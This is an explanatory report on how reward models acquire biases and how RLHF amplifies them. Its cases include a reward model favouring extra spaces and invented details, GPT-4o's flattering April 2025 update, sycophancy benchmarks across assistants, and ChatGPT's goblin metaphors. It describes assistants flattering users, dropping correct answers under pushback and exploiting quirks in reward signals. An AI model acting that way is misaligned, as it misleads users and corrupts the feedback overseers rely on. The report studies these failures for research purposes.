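The search's oddest finding was that the reward model favored extra spaces between words. One of the sampled answers about politics happened to contain a typo, so the search tested typos in general. Typos lowered the score by 0.40 on average and doubled words lowered it by 0.76, but extra spaces raised it by 0.91. Triple spaces, the next variation, raised it by 0.41, and the judge preferred the triple-spaced answer only 3% of the time. The preference for extra spaces also appeared on most other topics where users wanted plain conversational text.

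The finding about the made-up events was more worrying. The search produced the hypothesis that the reward model favored a short, uncited quotation from a named official. The researchers suspected a broader preference for specific false details that are not obviously wrong, and wrote a description of it themselves. Answers with such details scored 2.52 points higher on average, but the judge preferred them only 16% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 2.52-point difference corresponds to a predicted preference rate of 93%.

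A preference for invented details would probably affect an assistant much more than a preference for three spaces between words, because training can reinforce only what the policy samples. Language models already invent details when a user asks about something that never happened, but hardly any assistant puts three spaces between words. Wang and colleagues also caution that their method can find preferences that no policy would ever learn.

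Seventeen candidates from seven of the 20 topics reached the final test on new prompts. Ten passed, with statistically significant evidence both that the reward model favored the feature and that the judge disfavored it. The final test was stricter than the earlier ones, so some of the other seven may be real but weak. But all 17 had already passed a significance test that corrected for the number of candidates, so the seven failures are a reason to be cautious about a reward model bias reported from a single set of prompts.

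A reward model's preference may hold for only some kinds of request. On a broad mixture of prompts, the same reward model favoured bold text but none of the other six kinds of formatting that the researchers tested. On requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. An assistant trained with it might therefore develop a habit of using lists in how-to guides, which a test on a broad mixture of prompts would miss.

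The search can also miss some preferences. To test this, the researchers planted artificial preferences for features such as opening with "Sure" or using section headers. The first step often found them, even when the scores were very noisy, but it worked best when many answers had the feature and many didn't. It could easily overlook a word that appears in one answer in a thousand, however much the reward model rewarded it.

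### How good a standard is an AI judge?

What counts as a bias in this search depends partly on the preferences of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 17 candidates include brief explanations of technical terms in brackets, and advice to see a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing distress. Many readers would welcome both. Wang and colleagues checked the candidates by hand and kept only those they considered undesirable, but didn't ask a panel of users.

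A preference that the judge shares with the reward model is a bigger problem, because the definition of bias excludes it. If both score flattery highly, flattery doesn't count as a bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) lists several known habits of AI judges, which favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, their own writing and the writing of related models. The apparent preference for their own writing may be a preference for text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. Several of these habits resemble the biases that Fein and colleagues found in reward models, so agreement between a judge and a reward model is weak evidence that a preference is sound.

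Bharadwaj and colleagues directly measured how AI judges differ from people. They made 100 pairs of answers for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote was the standard. Three AI judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, evaluated the same pairs.

The AI judges picked the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people picked it about 50% of the time. With 100 pairs, the human figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. All three judges are now old, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not among them, so newer judges may do better. But a search that relied on any of them would have counted most flattery as an improvement.

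People are also an imperfect standard. Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited most of their participants through a website for paid studies and told them the task would take three or four minutes. Their votes reflect what people choose quickly, which may not be what they would want on reflection. Participants also chose the flattering version half the time, which is not a strong rejection of flattery. Fein and colleagues avoid both problems by using questions with right answers, but most of what people ask an assistant has no single right answer.

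### What raters choose

The same study offers some evidence of where the preferences start. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models, all trained on version 0.2 of Skywork's preference data. On average, they disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

The reward models matched human preferences most closely on lists. They preferred the list version 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. The averages for sycophancy are misleading. The reward models chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did, yet disagreed with them on about 41% of pairs, because they often chose the flattering answer where people did not, and the reverse.

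The researchers then looked at 2,500 examples from the training data. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The calculation from the previous section suggests that the imbalance for lists could have a large effect. Suppose a reward model turned each imbalance into a bonus by the Bradley–Terry formula. Lists would get 0.64 points and jargon 0.18. With β at 0.1, if each feature started in 1% of answers, lists would end up in 86% and jargon in 5.6%.

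So even a reward model that matched its raters exactly could give an assistant a habit of writing lists. Jargon needs more explanation, because the imbalance is small and the reward models' preference for it was strong. On the rewritten pairs, the average correlation between the five features and choices was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices, but the change of sign seems more important to me. On average, people slightly disliked these features in isolation, while the reward model favored them.

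One explanation is that annotators chose jargon-heavy answers for some other reason, such as their content, and the reward model, trained only on those choices, learned to favor jargon because that pattern was easier to learn. In another experiment in the paper, the researchers added training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature was marked as worse. The reward model's disagreement with people fell by 22.8% for vagueness and 17.1% for jargon, but rose slightly for lists and sycophancy. New data can therefore change these preferences, though this doesn't prove that the original data caused them.

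Raters also seem to like text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias*. They connect it to findings in psychology that people like what they have seen before and tend to believe text that is easy to read. In their model, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where *r*_true is the answer's real usefulness, ε is noise and π_ref is a base model, whose probabilities stand in for how typical the text is. If α is above zero, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

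They estimated α from 6,874 pairs of answers in the HelpSteer dataset. Raters had scored the answers in each pair as equally correct and had also rated their helpfulness. The more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5.

Putting this reward into the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective gives

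$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Training therefore raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than 1, which makes common answers more common. Suppose a base model produces four equally good coffee jokes 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. If the power, γ, is 2, the shares become 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect with an assistant that gives the same coffee joke five times in a row.

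The size of the effect is less certain than the formula suggests. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, γ would be an enormous 7. But the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability *per token*, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, correcting for this lowers γ to about 1.06. The effect still isn't negligible, because if one answer's tokens are on average 22% more probable than another's, its odds increase by a factor of 3.3, assuming that the helpfulness ratings and the reward use comparable scales.

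It's also unclear how much of this preference is a mistake. The texts in each pair were equally correct, but one may have been clearer than the other. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites evidence that deliberately improbable text is often incoherent, and raters are right to dislike incoherent text.

Typicality bias can help explain why assistants fall back on stock jokes and phrases. It is a poor explanation for a word that was rare in the base model and became common after training, because favoring typical answers over equally good ones makes rare answers rarer.

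### What the base model already favours

Some of a reward model's preferences may come from the language model it was built from. Christian and colleagues investigated this with one-word answers, which are short enough to test exhaustively. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the reply.

In their earlier work, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores on the question to variants of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama favored variants of "Freedom". The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

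To test whether this was a general pattern, the researchers used lists of words that psychologists associate with *agency* (success, skill, capability) and *communion* (love, friends, relationships). They scored these words with ten leading reward models, using 54 versions of the question. Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma group ranked communion words higher. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The difference was moderate. On average, the ten highest-scoring words included 5 communion words and no agency words in the Gemma group, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words in the Llama group.

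The language models already showed the same difference before they were turned into reward models. Llama gave relatively higher probabilities to agency words and Gemma to communion words, in both the chat versions and the original pretrained models. The researchers also calculated the implicit reward that would turn a small Gemma chat model into a small Llama one. "Freedom" ranked highest and "Love" ranked second from the bottom, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 chat models that they tried.

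The strongest evidence comes from reward models that the researchers trained themselves, starting from a Gemma model and a Llama model. They used the same data and training settings for both, so only the base model could explain a lasting difference. With about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, the gap between the Gemma and Llama reward models narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. The amount of data mattered more than its source. A different dataset gave much the same result, but it took about 100,000 pairs or more to largely remove the gap.

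Even that may not be enough in other cases. Reward models built on Qwen favoured communion words more strongly than those built on Gemma, and training on 100,000 pairs didn't make their preferences match those of either of the others. Another developer's Gemma and Llama reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. The training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, so it may have preserved the base model's preferences too.

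The preference between "Love" and "Freedom" shows that a reward model can have a preference its raters never expressed. Neither answer is wrong, so this isn't a bias in the same sense as a preference for invented details. Fein and colleagues' results are loosely consistent with this. Their three Skywork models went through the same training but were built on different language models, and they favored a user's wrong answer between 24% and 43% of the time. However, two of the three are Qwen models of different sizes, so model size seems to matter as well as family.

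Christian and colleagues measured scores for single words and didn't train assistants with these reward models. If the preferences carry over to assistants trained this way, they could spread from one model family to another. For instance, Rufus-Air, which is based on GLM, could pick up Qwen's preferences through its reward model.

### Traces of how the data was collected

A reward model can also learn things about its dataset that have little to do with quality. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for these by measuring how much a reward model's success on a pair depends on having seen it in training. They trained the same model on 25 overlapping parts of a dataset, so that each pair was in the training data 20 times and absent five times. The memorisation score for a pair is

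$$\mathrm{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w \succ y_l) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w \succ y_l) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

If the reward model gives the preferred answer a 95% chance of winning when it has been trained on the pair and 40% when it hasn't, the score is the difference, 0.55. A high score suggests that the pair is an exception the model had to memorize. If the model gets a pair right without training on it, the pair must fit some general rule the model has learned, which may be a sound rule or a shortcut.

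The researchers used two datasets of human preferences, PRISM and one the paper calls COMMUNITY. In PRISM, 21 language models wrote the answers, while in COMMUNITY one model wrote all the answers to a given prompt. The researchers then checked which features of a pair, including length, tone, refusals and facts about its rater, predicted its scores.

In PRISM, one of the strongest predictors was which model had written each answer. Nobody gave the reward model this information, so it must have picked it up from the models' styles. This shortcut works fairly well because people did prefer some models to others, but it fails when the usually better model writes the worse answer. The reward model could learn such cases when they were in its training data, but it did much worse on ones it hadn't seen. It also did worse when the same model had written both answers, because the shortcut couldn't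 distinguish them.

COMMUNITY lacks that clue, and there the reward model seems to have picked up on how the dataset's researchers recruited people. It did much worse on unseen pairs from raters who had at most finished secondary school. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these raters' command of English or in the topics they discussed, but nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment, meant to include more people with less education. The group's preferences may differ from other people's, so calling the pattern an "artefact" may be too dismissive. Either way, the reward model learned their choices case by case instead of learning a rule that covered them.

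On unseen pairs, the reward model tended to follow familiar shortcuts, favouring longer and more complex answers and answers that did what the user asked. It had to memorise the cases where people preferred a short answer or a refusal. In PRISM, the preferred answers in the pairs with the highest memorisation scores were often very brief, sometimes a single word.

Surprisingly, the three measures of sycophancy together contributed almost nothing to the predictions. When only the preferred answer accepted the user's framing without question, the reward model was *less* likely to get an unseen pair right. A general bias toward agreement would have made it more likely to. These are small reward models, mostly with a billion parameters, and the finding may not apply to the ones that Fein and colleagues tested. But it is evidence against the idea that any collection of human votes will teach a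 reward model to reward flattery.

The reward models also memorized most from pairs where the rater had scored one answer far above the other, although a general rule ought to be enough for these easy cases. The Bradley–Terry loss may encourage this, because it keeps falling as the gap between the model's two scores widens, even after the model ranks the answers correctly. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore suggest studying the loss.

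All of these results are associations, because the researchers didn't edit answers to see what would change. The features explained between a third and two-thirds of the variation in the scores. Each pair was left out of only five training runs, so its score on unseen data is a rough estimate. A smaller repeat of the experiment with a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions.

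If reward models do recognise a model by its style, an assistant could raise its score by imitating the style of a model that raters preferred, without copying any of its text. Fein and colleagues found weak correlations with particular models' styles, as one would expect in that case. Standard benchmarks could miss the problem, because their answers may come from the same models as the training data. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing reward models on answers from language models, and choices from groups of people, that were absent from training.

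## Why did ChatGPT turn flattering in April 2025?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the assistant had become too flattering. OpenAI later said one likely cause was a reward signal based on users' ratings, which the update had added.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

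### What OpenAI changed, and what its tests showed

OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately and then combines them. The April 2025 update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

It isn't clear how new OpenAI's use of thumbs ratings was. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, describes the ratings as something the company already used to teach its models. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood the second statement to mean that OpenAI had never before used them as an additional reward. He thought it was risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

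Unlike ordinary preference data, thumbs ratings come from the person who asked the question, and that person rates one answer without seeing an alternative. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because someone who asks whether their business plan is good may give one simply because they are pleased to hear that it is.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A simple weighted average shows how this could happen:

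$$r = (1-w)\,r_{\text{primary}} + w\,r_{\text{users}}$$

Suppose the primary signal takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer and user ratings add 0.5. If the starting model flatters in 20% of its answers and β is 0.1, the ideal policy flatters in 1.2% of answers when *w* is 0, in 5.8% when *w* is 0.2, and in 40% when *w* is 0.5. The primary signal's penalty for flattery is the same in all three cases. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights, so the example shows only that the explanation is plausible.

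OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed datasets before release, generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small share of users given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

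The A/B test was a poor check on this change. OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them. Similarly, in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the policies' proxy scores kept rising after their gold scores had started to fall.

OpenAI knows first-hand what it put into the update, what its tests found and when it acted, but its account of the cause is an inference. It worded that account cautiously, giving an "early assessment" that each change "may have played a part" and describing user feedback as "likely amplifying" the shift. Neither statement reports an experiment in which OpenAI retrained the model without the thumbs signal. The rollback doesn't show which change was responsible either, because it removed all of them at once. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy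 worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

### Do people's preferences reward agreement?

The explanation depends on people rating agreeable answers more highly, and there was already some evidence that they do. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants: two versions of Claude, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested AI assistants on four tasks. Assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution when the user claimed to like it, and more negative feedback when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with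 Llama 2 affected most. When a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet if asked.

To see whether preference data encouraged this, the researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used the features to predict which answer people had chosen, and were right on 71.3% of new pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, though people also favoured truthful answers.

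No single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about 6%, but an effect of that size could still matter. If agreeing with the user raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, training at β = 0.1 could take a policy from agreeing with users 20% of the time to agreeing 74% of the time.

Results were more mixed when Sharma and colleagues actually optimised against the reward model from Claude 2's training, which had learned from both human and AI judgements. When they used it to choose the best of up to 32 answers (best-of-N sampling), the chosen answers followed users' wrong suggestions less often and repeated fewer wrong attributions. During the RL that produced Claude 2, biased feedback and wrong attributions both increased, but they report no such increase in following wrong suggestions.

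The researchers also added a request for truthful answers, and the assistant's agreement to it, to the start of each conversation before the reward model scored it. Best-of-N then consistently selected less sycophantic answers. The reward model could therefore favour truthful answers more strongly than it did by default.

In a final experiment, users stated one of 266 common misconceptions and asked for a comment. The reward model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time, but it may have been rewarding the explanation rather than the agreement. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, though for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

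Human raters also preferred the explained correction overall, and became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. Flattery can't explain their mistakes, because they were not the users who held the false beliefs. They had no internet access to check the facts, and may have found well-written falsehoods convincing. If so, more votes from similar raters would not help much.

### When training makes agreement more common

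A reward model can favour agreement on some prompts and correction on others, which may explain the mixed results. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes agreement more common. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that endorse it and those that correct it. If training pushes only lightly against the reward, agreement on a prompt increases when

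$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[r \mid \text{agrees}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[r \mid \text{corrects}\big] > 0$$

For tilting to make agreement more common, the starting model's agreeing answers must score higher on average than its correcting answers. This is a special case of the covariance rule for how tilting changes a feature. The change is also larger the closer the starting model is to agreeing half the time. For the same Δ, a model that initially agrees half the time changes about 25 times as much as one that agrees 1% of the time.

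Under stronger optimisation (a lower β), the average of exp(*r*/β) matters instead of the average reward, so a few very high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose a model agrees with the user half the time, and every agreeing answer scores 1. When it corrects the user, 5% of its answers are excellent and score 5, while the rest score 0. The average correction scores only 0.25, so light training at β = 2 raises agreement slightly, to 51%. At β = 1, the excellent corrections outweigh the agreeing answers, and agreement falls to 25%. Rare but very persuasive flattery could instead increase agreement.

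The researchers trace Δ to the raters who label the data. For each pair of answers where one agrees with the user and the other corrects the user, they take the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing one, then average over all such pairs. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices and the reward model has unlimited data, Δ is positive exactly when this average is positive.

A reward model can learn to favour correction even when agreement wins most comparisons, because occasional strong objections to a sycophantic answer can outweigh many mild preferences for it. For example, if the agreeing answer has a 60% chance of winning in nine out of ten pairs but only a 1% chance in the tenth, it wins 54% of the time overall. Its average log-odds of winning is −0.09, however, so the learned reward favours correction.

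Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but don't test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person may believe the mistake in the question. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings fit this description, since they come from the user who asked.

They did test the link between Δ and best-of-N. For each question that included a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to an earlier answer, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with three open reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. They then had a different model answer the same questions. As N grew, the answers selected by best-of-N became more sycophantic on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

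This supports the theory, although the result was expected because best-of-N picks the response that the reward model scores highest. The estimate of 30% to 40% is less certain. The researchers used one system prompt to produce agreement and another to produce corrections, and the reward models may have scored the agreeing responses higher for their more encouraging style. The three reward models are also small, at 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

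The theory suggests a correction too, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing on a prompt is

$$\lambda(x) = \max\left\{0,\; \beta\log\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{agrees}]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{corrects}]}\right\}$$

If all agreeing answers score 0.5 higher than all corrections, the penalty is 0.5. Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with this penalty. To use it, a developer would need a detector that recognises even implied agreement, and the policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

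### Sycophancy before preference training

Some sycophancy exists before any preference training. Sharma and colleagues saw it in Claude 2 before RL began, and Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions. Other researchers found little or no sycophancy in base models. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that these studies measured two different behaviours.

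Researchers followed five families of open models from base model to release, testing 13 checkpoints (saved versions) on multiple-choice questions. In one test, the prompt included a claim such as "I think the answer is B". A model's *lead* is the difference in log-probability between its own answer and the suggested one, and the *push* is how much the claim reduces this lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

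Every base model already gave more weight to some sources than to others, such as a professor over a stranger who was usually wrong. The researchers compared ten pairs of claims across four datasets, and in 196 of 200 cases the same claim had the larger effect on both the base model and its released descendant. But part of the effect of these claims wasn't deference, because just mentioning an option, without endorsing it, had between half and all of the effect of a professor's claim.

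Post-training also increased the models' leads by a factor of about two to twenty. A released model may therefore change its answer less often than its base model even if it gives the user's claim just as much weight, so a low rate of changed answers is not good evidence that a model resists influence.

In the second test, the model answered first, and the user then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models mostly kept their correct answers on questions where their certainty was high. Every post-trained checkpoint changed its answer more often than its base model at every level of certainty, and on the least certain fifth of questions the released models changed more than half of their correct answers.

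This tendency had already appeared after SFT, before any preference training, so preference training is clearly not the only cause. In the Tülu 3 family, the SFT version gave in most often and DPO reduced the problem, but in the OLMo 2 family the problem increased at every stage. The main experiments covered only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the second test excluded OLMo 2's base model because it stopped answering with a letter.

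None of this contradicts the amplification theory, which requires some agreeing answers in the starting model for training to reinforce, but it does mean that "RLHF causes sycophancy" is too simple. It also doesn't explain the GPT-4o episode very well, because users were comparing two versions of the same assistant. OpenAI describes such updates as new post-training, so the earlier, more balanced version probably retained the same habits from pretraining. The cause must be mostly what changed between the two versions, which could include the SFT data as well as the reward signals. And Yao and colleagues measured whether models abandon correct answers, while GPT-4o's users were complaining about praise and encouragement.

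### Sycophancy in the assistants of 2026

Researchers still don't agree on what to measure as sycophancy. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five ways of defining it in experiments, and found that researchers were not checking whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) follows sycophancy through training with three benchmarks, and a model could easily do well on one and badly on another. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer under increasingly forceful objections, the second how often it echoes the user's opinions, and the third how often it protects the user's self-image instead of answering more frankly.

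*FIGS* (2026) tested recent assistants in multi-turn conversations and graded their answers on four levels. The table gives the number of answers at the most severe level, first with the ordinary prompt and then with one that emphasises facts.

| Model | Severe failures, ordinary prompt | Severe failures, factual prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81 of 390 (20.8%) | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50 of 390 (12.8%) | 0 |
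| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31 of 386 (8.0%) | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 of 390 (3.1%) | 0 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also had 12 severe failures with the ordinary prompt. The two OpenAI models differ by a factor of four, so knowing which company made an assistant doesn't reliably predict how sycophantic it will be.

*Pander Score* (2026) measures how much a model's stated confidence in a claim changes with the view implied by the user's prompt. In ordinary conversation, the leading models' scores ranged from about zero for Claude Fable 5 to +28 for Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2. All 18 models in the study were much more likely to go along with doubtful claims when the prompt was an instruction. A low score in conversation is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves when a user asks it to carry out a task.

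In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ten models responded to people describing work or personal conflicts. GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 were the most sycophantic, with average scores above 4.30, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least. Many of the models validated people more in personal conflicts than in work conflicts. Other language models scored the responses. The older AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose flattering answers far more often than people did, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the scores.

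Reducing sycophancy can also make an assistant worse at giving deserved support. In *FIGS*, the factual prompt reduced sycophancy in every model, but every model also failed more often to validate users when it should have. The failure rate rose from 0.9% to 25.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic found a milder trade-off in its own tests of Claude Sonnet 5. The model was "markedly improved" on sycophancy compared with Sonnet 4.6, but it gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which were too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

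## Why did ChatGPT start mentioning goblins, and why did the habit spread?

Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, ChatGPT increasingly compared things to goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Users reported phrases such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins", quoted in Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal for one of ChatGPT's optional personalities in *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April. It also published some measurements of that signal. When GPT-4o developed the much larger habit of flattery a year earlier, OpenAI named a likely cause but published no measurements of the reward signal it suspected.

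OpenAI first investigated because users found GPT-5.1 oddly overfamiliar. It checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen ChatGPT mention goblins a few times asked colleagues to include the word. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI gives no absolute rates, so "goblin" could still have been very rare, and nobody was alarmed at the time. The habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, some users complained that the word was in "almost every conversation".

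### The Nerdy personality

ChatGPT lets users choose a personality, which adds instructions to the system prompt. The instructions for the "Nerdy" personality described a wise mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. The parts OpenAI published don't mention creatures.

Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. This figure alone doesn't show that training was responsible, because a playful prompt encourages playful metaphors, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may talk about fantasy games more than other users do.

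PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* lists figures from an OpenAI chart of how goblin mentions changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient | fell |
| Professional | fell |

Goblin mentions under Nerdy rose about 40-fold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. If these are rates per response, the 78-fold gap between Nerdy and other answers was measured on GPT-5.4, and the other personalities together behaved roughly like Default, then Nerdy answers from GPT-5.2 mentioned goblins only about three times as often as other answers. In that case, most of the gap must have come from training, unless OpenAI rewrote the prompt between the two models.

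### What the reward audit found

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare RL rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the rollouts with either word higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with the reward favouring creatures in 16 of them. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward and the datasets were independent, the reward would favour creatures in 16 or more of 21 datasets only about 1.3% of the time. However, OpenAI was comparing several signals to find one that stood out. If it had compared 50 signals unrelated to creatures, there would be about an even chance of at least one result this strong by luck. The evidence is stronger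 than that suggests, because OpenAI already suspected its personality training before the audit.

The percentage also gives the direction of the preference but not its size, which may have been small. By the tilting formula, a bonus of 0.37 raises the odds of a word 40-fold when β is 0.1.

It's less clear that the signal favoured the creatures themselves. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and a reward for playfulness should favour it for those reasons. If those were the only reasons, the word could never become more common than it already was among the most playful answers. OpenAI writes that it "unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures", which implies a direct preference. One could test this by replacing "goblin" with another metaphor in an otherwise unchanged answer and comparing the scores, but OpenAI doesn't report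 such a test.

It is also unclear whether the signal came from a reward model trained on human preferences or from an AI grader given a written description of the personality. Mother Jones writes that the training used rankings by human evaluators, and eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* says that "human reviewers" unknowingly rewarded creature metaphors, but OpenAI's report makes neither claim. Since the signal served a single personality, an AI grader seems at least as likely. The case is therefore good evidence that a reward can make a model overuse a word, but it doesn't show that people like the goblin references.

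### Why goblins?

ChatGPT must have mentioned goblins a few times before the reward could make it do so more often. OpenAI doesn't explain where those first mentions came from, and says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

Users had their own theories. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, one commenter pointed out that engineers already talk about gremlins in the machine. Such metaphors convey a lot in one word, which could make a model more likely to use them when explaining messy systems. Another theory, quoted in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is that models trying too hard to write well overuse one or two tricks.

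Both ideas are plausible but untested. They fit the wider pattern fairly well, because OpenAI later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. That looks like a preference for a type of metaphor. But neither theory explains why "goblin" rose more than "gremlin", the usual word for a technical fault. The difference may be due to chance, if goblins happened to appear in a few high-scoring answers early on.

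### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. To see whether the style was spreading, it tracked creature words during training both with and without that prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

This is possible because the same weights produce both kinds of answer. A word's use can grow by the same proportion in both and still be much rarer in one. If a word went from 1% to 4% of Nerdy answers and from 0.01% to 0.04% of the others, its use would have quadrupled in both, but few users outside Nerdy would notice.

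The figures from live use look very different from the training figures. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose 40-fold under Nerdy but only 1.6-fold under Default, and they fell under two other personalities. OpenAI doesn't explain why the two sets of figures differ. The training figures come from a model that was still learning, whereas the live figures compare two finished models, and other parts of training may have made creature words less common again in the plainer styles.

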